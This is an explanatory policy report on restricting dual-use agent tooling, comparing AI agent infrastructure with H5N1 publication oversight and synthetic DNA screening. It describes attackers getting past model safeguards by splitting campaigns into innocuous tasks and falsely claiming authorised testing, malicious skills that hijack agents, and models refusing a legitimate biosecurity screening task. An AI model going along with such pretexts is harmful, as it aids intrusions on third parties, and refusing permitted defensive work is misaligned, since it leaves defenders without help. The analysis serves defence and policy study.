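# Dual-use agent tooling: can the infrastructure AI agents rely on be restricted in ways that favour defenders?

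## What agent tooling is and what it means to restrict it selectively

Agent tooling is the software through which an AI model acts on the world. A language model on its own only produces text. Connecting it to programs that can read files, run commands or contact other computers turns it into an agent, a model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model answers a question in one pass, whereas an agent gathers what it needs, acts, looks at the result and adjusts.

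Much of this tooling is dual-use, meaning that it serves both protection and harm. Penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, need the same scanners and password crackers as a thief. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this overlap makes policy hard. Automated vulnerability discovery helps build strong defences, but attackers also use it, so a measure against attackers can hinder defenders too. A differential restriction aims to hinder attackers more than defenders. Whether anyone can design one depends on which part of the tooling it restricts and who can enforce it there.

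### One port scan, layer by layer

A port scan checks which network services a computer offers to the outside. Kali Linux's *Kali & LLM* (2026) walks through a port scan that an AI agent carries out. Kali Linux is an operating system for penetration testers. The target is a practice machine that the developers of the scanner Nmap keep online and permit people to scan.

The tester types a request in plain English into Claude Desktop, an application from the AI company Anthropic. The application passes it to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which runs on Anthropic's servers. The model requests a port scanner, and Claude Desktop asks the tester whether to allow this. Claude Desktop then sends the request over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call external tools. The request goes to an MCP server, a program that offers such tools. This server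 runs on a second computer and is 56 kilobytes in size, according to Kali Linux's *mcp-kali-server* page. It starts the scanner, Nmap, and sends the result back to the model fourteen seconds later. The model then reports the result to the tester in a sentence. If the task needed more steps, the model would choose the next command.

Claude Desktop is the harness here, the program that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and passes back the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) also requires a harness to manage what the model has in view and to have control mechanisms such as limits and checks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the word more broadly, for everything except the model. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of control, because the tools often come from someone other than the maker of the harness.

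The last two kinds of tooling are skills and registries. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that the agent reads the instructions into its working context and may run the scripts with the agent's privileges. The tester in our Kali example could have loaded a skill on how to examine a web server methodically. A registry is a catalogue from which users or agents find and install tools or skills. ClawHub and skills.sh both list skills. The tester fetched the MCP server from Kali's own package repository, which serves the same purpose.

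Nothing in this chain proves that the user has permission to scan the target. The command in the server's log consists of the scanner's name, one option and the target's address, and it would have the same form with a stranger's address. The model is the only layer that might check what the scan is for, and it can rely only on what the user tells it.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign against roughly 30 organisations, which the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside their own framework and used MCP servers to connect it to ordinary open-source scanners and password crackers. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers split the campaign into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and told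 the model they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and banned the accounts.

Attackers can also avoid suppliers that could ban their accounts. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, with access gained or data stolen at ten of them. The harness was a copy of Cairn, an open-source penetration-testing framework, that the attackers had modified by adding a pack of exploitation skills. The models were GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and two versions of DeepSeek V4. All are open-weight models, which means their developers publish the parameters and anyone with the hardware can run them. Each operation generated a file declaring that a client had approved the work, and none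 of the models refused. An honest tester would tell the agent much the same thing, so a model that sees only the text cannot distinguish an attacker from a tester.

Honest testers do use Cairn. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre (2026) found a considerable number of apparently legitimate security tests, as well as more than 20 exposed control panels that were probably in malicious hands.

### Who can refuse a user

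A restriction needs a choke point, a place where most users must pass and someone can refuse them. The layers differ in whether they have one.

| Layer | Who controls it | What limits that control |
|---|---|---|
| Model that its developer hosts | The developer, which can see requests and close accounts | Users can lie about their purpose or move to another model |
| Open-weight model | Whoever runs a copy | The publisher cannot recall copies |
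| Harness | Its developer, or the operator once the source code is public | Operators can strip the checks out of a public harness |
| Protocol | The maintainers of the standard | Applications and servers connect without going through the maintainers |
| Tool or MCP server | Its author until release, then whoever runs it | Old copies keep working |
| Skill | Its author until release, then whoever holds a copy | Anyone can copy and rewrite plain text |
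| Registry | The operator of the catalogue | Users can install the same files from elsewhere |

The developer of a hosted model has the most power to restrict its use, and developers do use that power. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. When the company analysed those accounts, it concluded that orchestration, meaning how well an actor makes tools and steps work together, separated high-risk actors from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer did. Orchestration is largely handled by the harness, and outsiders have little control over a harness once its source code is public.

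Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that offensive capability belongs to the model and the harness together. They cite a comparison in which one model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 tasks, depending on the harness. They conclude that restricting the model is necessary but not sufficient, and that whoever builds the harness should have to assess the whole system. Existing regulation recognises providers, deployers, distributors and importers, but harness builders do not fit cleanly into any of these roles. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, also concludes that evaluating a model alone is not enough.

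The argument is persuasive about who should assess a harness, but less helpful in identifying who can stop one. The attackers in the Cairn case adapted their own harness on their own server, so a duty of assessment would not have hindered them.

### Tools that betray their users and tools that obey them

Talk of "dangerous" skills and MCP servers runs together two problems that call for different remedies.

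Some tools harm the person who installs them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports that attackers write malicious skills to steal data, hijack the agent or keep lasting access, and that they hide the harmful part either in a script or in the written instructions. Estimates of how common these skills are vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a survey of 98,380 skills from public registries in which researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, under 0.2%. It also cites a report by the networking company Cisco that a single campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, about a fifth of the registry. These figures can both be right, because the survey covered several sources and counted only skills whose bad behaviour the researchers could confirm, while Cisco described a large campaign at one registry.

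Other tools, such as Nmap and Cairn, work as advertised, but people use them against others. Differential restriction is one response to this kind of misuse.

The user's intention separates the two problems, since both can involve harm to other people's systems. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, has a category for skills that alter such systems, but it describes changes the user did not request. A skill that attacks a stranger's server at the user's request is working as intended, so it does not fit that category.

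This matters for enforcement because reviewers who hunt for malicious skills look for a mismatch between what a skill promises and what it does, and an attack tool that works as described has no such mismatch. The listing for skills.sh's *cairn-ai-pentest* (2026), a skill for running Cairn, includes an automated audit by the security company Socket. The audit found no clear theft of credentials and did not confirm the skill as malware. It found that the skill's behaviour fitted its purpose, but rated the skill high-risk because that purpose gives an agent the power to scan and exploit systems autonomously. The same "Warn" label also covers an unsafe way of running commands, which is a danger to the user.

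### Neutral in rule, neutral in effect

A policy is neutral in rule if it treats all users and purposes alike, and neutral in effect if it helps attackers and defenders equally. It can be either one without the other. People who defend open tooling as "neutral" usually mean that it is neutral in rule.

CyberStrikeAI, an open-source AI penetration-testing platform, carried a notice telling users to run it only on systems they owned or had explicit authority to test. The notice applied to everyone but could restrict only those who would obey it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the notice did little to stop attackers from automating intrusions with the tool.

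A requirement that a human approve each dangerous step has a similar defect. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that approval lets a well-meaning operator prevent an accident, but a malicious operator will approve the attack. The delay therefore falls on defenders. In their survey of 274 papers, Shahriar and colleagues found that offensive agents are more autonomous than defensive ones, which often have to wait for a human, presumably because they work on systems that somebody needs to keep running.

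Equal access can also favour attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that defenders hesitate to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard way to assure their quality, a constraint attackers do not face. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) argues that the defensive advantage goes to those who can access, afford and operate the most capable systems. A free tool may greatly help a bank's security team but be no use to a school that doesn't have one. Happe and colleagues conclude that autonomous attack agents favour attackers in the short term, though the same technology may eventually spread good defensive practice more widely.

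That conclusion rests on an ethical and economic analysis rather than a count of breaches, and some field evidence is more favourable to defenders. Zorz writes that the researchers who investigated the Cairn intrusions thought AI had raised the volume of exploitation but not its complexity, so patching and careful handling of credentials still work. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which the attackers' agents relied on standard tools and left distinct traces, which help defenders who are watching for them.

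A restriction can also be partial in rule but not in effect. If a service admits only security professionals but accepts the user's word, an attacker gets in as easily as a tester. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had claimed to be security professionals.

### When a restriction pays

In June 2025, policy researchers proposed "differential access", a strategy in which AI developers shape access to cyber capabilities to give defenders an advantage. The strategy has three approaches, and developers move from one to the next as a system's capability rises.

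- **Promote access** suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer spreads them widely, by open release or by early-access programmes and financial incentives for particular defenders.
- **Manage access** suits the middle of the range. The developer sorts users into tiers: the maker of a major operating system might get a model with minimal safeguards, a smaller security firm might be able to write a demonstration exploit but not plan a campaign against a named target, and everyone else gets the ordinary, guarded version.
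- **Deny by default** is for capabilities that could, for example, give a poorly resourced hacker the powers of a state. Only a few defenders get in. At the extreme, the owner keeps the system to itself and runs security tests for others as a service.

Even the strictest approach leaves defenders some access, because without any they would grow steadily more exposed to adversaries who had built, stolen or downloaded similar tools. The narrow approaches still put water utilities, schools and hospitals at a disadvantage, since these are attractive targets but rarely among the first to receive scarce tools. Vetted access means supplying a capability only to users whose identity or purpose someone has checked, and its central difficulty is deciding who counts as a defender.

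A developer can use the three approaches to decide how strict to be at a given level of capability, but not to judge whether a particular restriction does more good than harm. As a rough criterion, Happe and colleagues suggest withholding a tool if it lowers the barrier to malicious use significantly more than it aids defence. Simple arithmetic makes this criterion more exact.

Let *B* be the total benefit that defenders draw from a tool and *H* the total harm that attackers do with it, in the same units. A restriction stops a share *a* of attacker use and a share *d* of defender use. It prevents harm of *aH* and forfeits benefit of *dB*, so it pays when *aH* is larger than *dB*, or

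*a* / *d* > *B* / *H*.

The left-hand side is the restriction's selectivity, and the right-hand side is the threshold it must exceed. That threshold depends on the tool, not the restriction.

Suppose a thousand defenders gain 1 unit each from a tool, and 20 attackers do 40 units of harm each. Then *B* is 1,000, *H* is 800 and the threshold is 1.25.

| Restriction | *a* | *d* | Selectivity | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net |
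|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 400 | 900 | −500 |
| Vetting | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 400 | 100 | +300 |
| Vetting, when 80% of the blocked attackers find a substitute | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 80 | 100 | −20 |

The ban and the vetting scheme stop the same number of attackers and differ only in how many defenders they stop. Announcements of a crackdown rarely include the number of defenders stopped.

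The last row shows substitution, in which attackers switch to another tool, copy or supplier after a restriction. If a share *r* of the blocked attackers find an equally good replacement, the effective value of *a* falls to *a*(1 − *r*). In the example, vetting has no net benefit once *r* exceeds 75%.

Rates of that order are plausible where the source code is already public. The Chinese security company ThreatBook acquired CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and announced in its *News Releases* on 26 November that it was ending the open-source version and replacing it with a "Pro" version. By then the project had more than 1,300 forks, copies that other people can develop further, and The Hacker News found independent ones still online after the withdrawal. The Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies had just warned of attacks with several comparable tools, including Cairn, so an attacker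 who didn't want an old copy had alternatives. The number of forks shows how little the withdrawal could remove from circulation, but it doesn't measure *r*, since a fork may be unused or belong to a defender.

Defenders can switch too, which lowers *d* in the same way. If both sides switched at the same rate, the restriction would be just as selective but have less effect. The rates are unlikely to match, however. ThreatBook warned users to question the safety of forks, and a company with a network to protect has reason to heed that warning, whereas an attacker on a rented server has less to lose from a malicious copy. The risk that a tool will harm its own user can therefore affect how selective a restriction on misuse is.

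The model treats all attackers as equal, but a restriction is most likely to stop the weakest. Suppose that ten of the 20 attackers do 10 units of harm each and the other ten do 70. Total harm is still 800, but vetting that stops only the weaker ten prevents 100 units of harm and loses 100 units of benefit, so it gains nothing. Counting shares of harm and benefit instead of shares of users fixes this, if those shares can be estimated. The model also treats *B* and *H* as independent, although much of a penetration test's value comes from preventing attacks, so a restriction that removed the attackers would also reduce the benefit of testing. Finally, the model leaves out time. If attackers need six months to find a substitute, defenders have that long to patch.

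The arithmetic also omits what a supplier learns from attackers while they use services it can monitor. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the attackers were using its model on its servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers with a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline and outside anyone's oversight. If a restriction drives attackers to such models, defenders lose that source of information.

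## The bird flu papers and the oversight of dual-use biology research

In late 2011 the US government tried to share dangerous findings with defenders while keeping them from attackers. The findings were in two unpublished papers on H5N1, a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and almost never spreads between them, but often kills the people it does infect. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for people.

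The US government had asked for this research. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* recounts that in 2006 a panel advising the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, called for experiments on how bird flu might start spreading between people. NIH then funded both groups. The panel paid close attention to laboratory safety, but one member, the virologist Robert Webster, recalled that worries about misuse "didn't really surface".

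### The board reverses its advice

The government sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. On 21 November 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the work. Only approved scientists and health officials would get the full version. The board had never asked for such a restriction before. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members said the world could start preparing for a natural pandemic once it knew that such a virus was possible, without knowing how to make one.

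The advice was not binding, because the US health department had no authority over publishers. The editors of *Nature* and *Science* still held the papers back. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that before deciding whether to cut anything, the editors wanted to know how genuine researchers would get any omitted parts.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work to make highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with H5N1 strains that already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research continued. US agencies agreed to observe the pause, which the researchers extended until January 2013.

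In February a WHO meeting in Geneva favoured full publication after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public. The NSABB considered revised versions at the end of March. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The viruses in the revised papers did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the majority no longer expected the data to enable misuse in the near term. New field evidence suggested that the findings would help people monitor wild viruses. Members also feared that withholding the findings would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling".

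By then the board also had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, because NIH's director, Francis Collins, had told members that the government could not quickly create a system for releasing the details selectively. Paul Keim, the acting chair, and several others still thought that controlled access would have been better. The board never got to compare openness with a working system of vetted access, so its reversal is weak evidence that openness was the right policy.

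The Dutch government treated publication as an export. It insisted that Fouchier obtain a licence under European rules on dual-use goods before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, an American journal. He objected that the rules exempt basic research, but he applied, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the requirement had been lawful. The licence requirement gave the Dutch authorities a power to refuse that the US health department lacked, but neither could control who read the paper once *Science* printed it.

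### Why the need-to-know system never appeared

The board first planned a form of vetted access, but participants at the WHO meeting concluded that nobody could settle in time which organisation would decide who got the details, or by what criteria. The legitimate users included surveillance laboratories and vaccine researchers in many countries. An American promise of selective access sounded like a refusal to officials in places such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers. *Science* supported an international access system, but the editors of *Nature* said they would not in future redact key details or limit them to chosen readers.

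The law also made it hard to share the papers only with those who needed them. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave fundamental research open and to classify it in the rare cases that require secrecy. Classification would have shut out many of the foreign scientists who needed the papers. According to the Congressional Research Service, US export controls exempt fundamental research, but work loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. Sharing controlled details with a foreign colleague in the same American laboratory can then count as an export. Other countries had their own export rules, and some had freedom-of-information laws that might have forced officials to release what they received.

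An international agreement caused more difficulty. Under the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, adopted in 2011, countries share virus samples and receive some of the benefits of research on them. Governments that supplied samples could have seen secrecy as a breach of the agreement and stopped sending them.

The details could also have leaked, because they would have gone to scattered groups under different legal systems, with no agreed penalty for passing them on. Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Some participants in Geneva pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors removed.

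Some of these problems could be solved. The US already vets researchers who handle certain dangerous pathogens, and the Congressional Research Service thought a similar system for papers might be feasible with enough federal investment. The arms-control researcher John Steinbruner and his colleagues had recognised the need for one about five years before the dispute. In its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (November 2012), the NSABB still found no mechanism between open publication and heavy restriction such as classification. The board needed a system of vetted access within months, but negotiating one takes years.

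### Surveillance, vaccines and the missing patch

The best argument for openness is that the virus keeps evolving in poultry whether or not journals publish the research. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread between mammals. Fouchier's team argued in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012) that there was no evidence for the common assumption that a transmissible strain would be less virulent. If the assumption was wrong, governments would have to plan for far more hospital cases and deaths. Laboratories that know which genetic changes matter can look for them in field samples, and health officials can use the same knowledge to choose vaccine strains.

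But publication is irreversible, and the weakness it reveals can't be fixed quickly. Developers can often patch a disclosed software flaw within days, whereas protecting a population against a new influenza virus means making and distributing vaccines or drugs on a huge scale. The NSABB judged in November 2012 that the available countermeasures would not be enough for a widespread H5N1 emergency, and suggested that it might be right to delay publishing some findings until better countermeasures existed. The six dissenters added that surveillance at the time was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread, so attackers could use the data well before defenders benefited from it.

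If a single misuse could start a pandemic, the harm *H* in the previous section's arithmetic may be so large that the threshold for selectivity is close to zero and even a clumsy restriction passes, but it still has to stop somebody. Redaction would mainly have stopped people who could follow a method but not devise one, because the most expert attackers could perhaps have reconstructed the missing details and the least expert could not have used them.

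It is hard to say how many such people there are. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, came to support redaction because he thought the work too easy to repeat. The Congressional Research Service noted that even someone who had the methods would need further knowledge and skill to repeat it, and that there was no accepted way to calculate the probabilities.

### From seven categories to a funding ban

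Both sides on the board agreed that the papers had reached them far too late. The idea of checking such work earlier went back to the Fink report of 2004, named after the geneticist Gerald Fink. He chaired a National Academies committee that Congress had requested after the anthrax letters of 2001. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved scrutiny: those that would

- make a vaccine ineffective,
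- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs,
- make a pathogen more virulent,
- make it more transmissible,
- change the range of hosts it can infect,
- help it evade detection, or
- help someone turn it into a weapon.

The report also called for the advisory board that became the NSABB. In 2007 the board proposed that researchers and their institutions screen their own projects, but the government largely did not use the proposal because scientists resisted the extra work. Keim later said that the bird flu projects fell into at least two of Fink's categories.

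The government finally issued a policy on "dual use research of concern" in March 2012, while the board was reconsidering the papers. The term meant life-science research that could reasonably be expected to yield something people could directly misapply, with serious and broad consequences. In its first review under the policy, NIH found 785 projects that used the listed pathogens or toxins. It classed ten as research of concern, seven of them involving influenza, and worked out precautions with the researchers for each.

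A 2014 policy gave research institutions a formal role in the reviews. That October, the government also paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The pause covered work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The government lifted it in December 2017, when the health department adopted a special review for proposals for such research. A 2024 policy combined the two systems of oversight.

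In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for stricter rules. At the signing, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued that this research does not protect against pandemics and could cause one through a leak. Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines passed without a new policy. The new policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026 and replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents.

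| | 2012 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens and toxins | 15 on a list | Any biological agent |
| Type of experiment | Seven effects, close to Fink's categories | Nearly the same seven, if the results could seriously harm society |
| Who checks first | The funding agency | The researcher, who must attest in writing, and the institution |
| Who reviews doubtful cases | The funding agency, with the institution | One independent body for the whole government |
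| Result | Precautions, with redaction, classification or loss of funding as last resorts | No federal money for work that meets the definition; other projects can proceed after review |

The 2012 policy exempted work that disrupts immunity or undermines a vaccine if it had a clinical or agricultural justification. The 2026 definition drops that exemption, a small change in wording that matters for defenders, although a footnote directs reviewers to weigh the value of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. Purely computational research remains permitted unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and up to five years of future federal life-science funding.

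In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that projects already flagged under the order would stay paused until the agency had issued guidance and the independent body existed. The policy's deadlines were 17 November for the guidance and 18 October for the body. By early December there was no public evidence that either step had been completed.

### Reviewing the work before it starts

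Review before an experiment can be much more selective than censorship at publication, mainly because reviewers have more choices. They can ask for a different experiment that answers the same scientific question, as the NSABB recommended in November 2012. Defenders then get most of the benefit, and nobody can leak the most dangerous details because they are never produced. Early review can also reduce the risk of a laboratory accident, which redacting a paper cannot do.

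This advantage depends on finding a safer experiment. Reviewers sort projects rather than people, so if they forbid a project outright, defenders lose its results along with attackers. NIH's first review came closer to the ideal because it singled out about 1.3% of the projects it examined and attached precautions to them. The burden on defenders was therefore probably light, but the figure doesn't show how many attackers the precautions would have stopped.

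The projects suspended since 2025 show how the advantage can disappear. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute over the new policy, 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The government also halted some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. Officials promise that the new policy will be clearer. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal preparedness agency, presents it as a single standard that replaces several subjective ones. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall sees it as an attempt to discourage all infectious-disease research.

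Early review can also miss risks. In 2001, researchers working on pest control unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that overcame vaccination in mice. A reviewer reading their proposal would probably not have foreseen this. The 2026 policy therefore requires researchers to keep reassessing their work and to stop if it may have crossed the policy's threshold. Keim had complained that the 2012 policy let interested parties judge the risks. The new independent body should help with that if it has enough staff and expertise.

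A more serious limit is that the oversight works through public funding. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service reported that the federal government paid for 53% of basic research and 39% of applied research in the United States. The 2026 policy covers some privately funded work at institutions that also take federal grants, but it only encourages other institutions to follow it, and a full ban would need new legislation. Private and foreign laboratories can still do the experiments, just as developers of hacking agents can work without a grant. Screening synthetic DNA orders adds a check at the supplier, which researchers need no matter who pays for the work.

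## Screening of orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA online by sending a sequence, written in the four letters of the genetic code, to a company that makes the molecule and ships it. The service supplies people who develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and industrial products, which makes it biology's nearest equivalent to the shared infrastructure that AI agents use. It could also supply someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) recounts how a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 from a company that had not properly vetted the purchase.

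Suppliers began to screen orders in the late 2000s, mostly voluntarily. They check both the sequence ordered and the customer's identity. In 2006, the NSABB had recommended that the government focus on the step that turns a digital sequence into a physical one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that this step matters because a sequence, however it was designed, must become a molecule before it can do anything in a living system.

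### From order to shipment

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance from 2024, issued by the US government, the UK government, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group. All four ask suppliers to make light checks on every customer and heavier ones on anyone who orders a "sequence of concern", a stretch of genetic material that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent. Two of the paper's three authors work at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that supports screening worldwide and publishes standard forms for suppliers.

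A researcher at a young vaccine company might want a gene from a tightly regulated virus. When she opens an account, the supplier asks for her name, contact details, shipping address and employer. It checks her name against government watchlists and confirms that the other details are consistent with each other.

Software then compares her sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Most customers' sequences don't match anything, and their orders go ahead. A match can also be harmless, because dangerous microbes have genes for routine cell functions too. Several screening tools therefore sort matches by seriousness, including UltraSEQ, from the research organisation Battelle, which has five tiers. The 2024 US rules also let suppliers exempt listed sequences that posed no known danger, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

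Our researcher's gene does match, so a member of the supplier's staff takes over. He confirms her identity more carefully, perhaps by video call or from an official document. He looks for publications, grants or permits that connect her with this virus, and asks what she wants the gene for. If her company has a biosafety officer, that person's signature can be enough to confirm her purpose. If it doesn't, the IBBIS guidance recommends at least two other signs that the company is genuine, such as legal registration and regulatory approval for its work.

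The supplier can then ship the order, ask for more evidence or refuse. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, the supplier reports a refused order to the authorities where appropriate, and the government finds out whether a criminal was behind it. Records allow investigators to return to an order later, and the newest US policy requires suppliers to keep them for at least eight years.

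A customer's purpose is the hardest thing to verify. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers often write only "research purposes". Even a full answer can be hard to assess, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about another. The IBBIS forms therefore rely more on evidence about the customer than on the customer's own description. A DNA supplier can also telephone the customer's institution, whereas the AI models in the Cairn intrusions had only the operator's word that a client had approved the attack.

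### Why most customers barely notice

Screening can be selective mainly because dangerous sequences are a small part of what people order. The product is also physical, so the supplier can hold the parcel until it is satisfied, whereas a software registry loses control of a file at the first download. The buyer has to give a delivery address and usually has an employer and a record of published work. Production has historically taken place in specialised facilities, so a modest number of large companies can cover much of the market.

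*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that screening a gene-length order costs £0.10 for the sequence and £0.95 for the customer. For orders that the software has flagged, the customer check costs £73. Dividing £0.95 by £73 suggests that suppliers fully investigate at most about one order in 77, or 1.3%. The two figures come from separate papers and may not be strictly comparable, but the burden clearly falls on a small minority of orders.

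Suppose the benefit of synthetic DNA to defenders is ten times the harm attackers would do with it. Screening that reduced this benefit by 1.3% would be worthwhile if it prevented more than 13% of the harm. The real loss may well be lower, because an investigation usually only delays honest customers.

Counting orders can understate the loss to defenders, though, because the customers who trigger an investigation include the people working on vaccines and treatments for the worst pathogens. If screening drove many of them away, defenders would lose far more than 1.3% of the benefit.

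### Mistakes and who pays for them

Acelas and colleagues tested how well people and AI models carry out the customer checks. They built 41 profiles from real researchers and paired each with an invented order for a sequence of concern. Two customer-screening specialists then checked, for example, whether the customer worked at the stated institution and whether the customer or institution was on a sanctions list. They were right 89.0% of the time, even with up to half an hour for each profile. The best AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to research and sanctions databases, was right 90.2% of the time, a difference too small to be meaningful.

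The cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, including the time of a human who reviewed the model's findings and decided what to do with the order. This is a large saving for a supplier with thin margins. The accuracy figures are less informative than they look because they combine missed warnings with false alarms, the person who graded the answers knew which ones came from the machines, and nobody assessed the final decisions to ship or refuse.

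The team also had to exclude several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. Safeguards meant to stop attackers therefore hindered people building a defence.

Screening errors affect some honest customers more than others. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, scientists at respected universities commonly use private email accounts, so a check for an institutional address counts against them. Watchlists produce false matches between people with similar names, especially when the names are transliterated from other scripts. In an early form, IBBIS asked every established institution for a formal biosafety sign-off. It changed the form after learning that some highly reputable laboratories, including some funded by the Institut Pasteur, have no such procedure.

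Suppliers have their own reasons to dislike investigating orders. Some worried that customers would take offence at having to prove their legitimacy. Companies that investigate also bear a cost that some competitors don't, and cheaper checks can reduce that disadvantage but not eliminate it.

### Who has to screen

Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. The IGSC's shared protocol was partly an attempt to stop customers from shopping around for a company that would sell without screening. Every supplier outside the system raises the rate of substitution, as the term was used earlier.

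In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio set out the organisation's goals for 2030. More than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers would recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get genetic material cheaply and with little trouble. Without this last goal, a supplier could meet the others by refusing anyone who looked unusual.

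The US government first issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. In April 2024 the White House went further with a framework tied to federal research money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that researchers with federal life-science grants would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. The May 2025 executive order also told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

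| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides (letters of the code), with a planned reduction to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who vouches for the screening | Mainly the supplier | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests the screening services |
| Benchtop machines | Controls on their sale | New machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited offline use |
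| Suspicious orders | Suppliers should report them | Screening services also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

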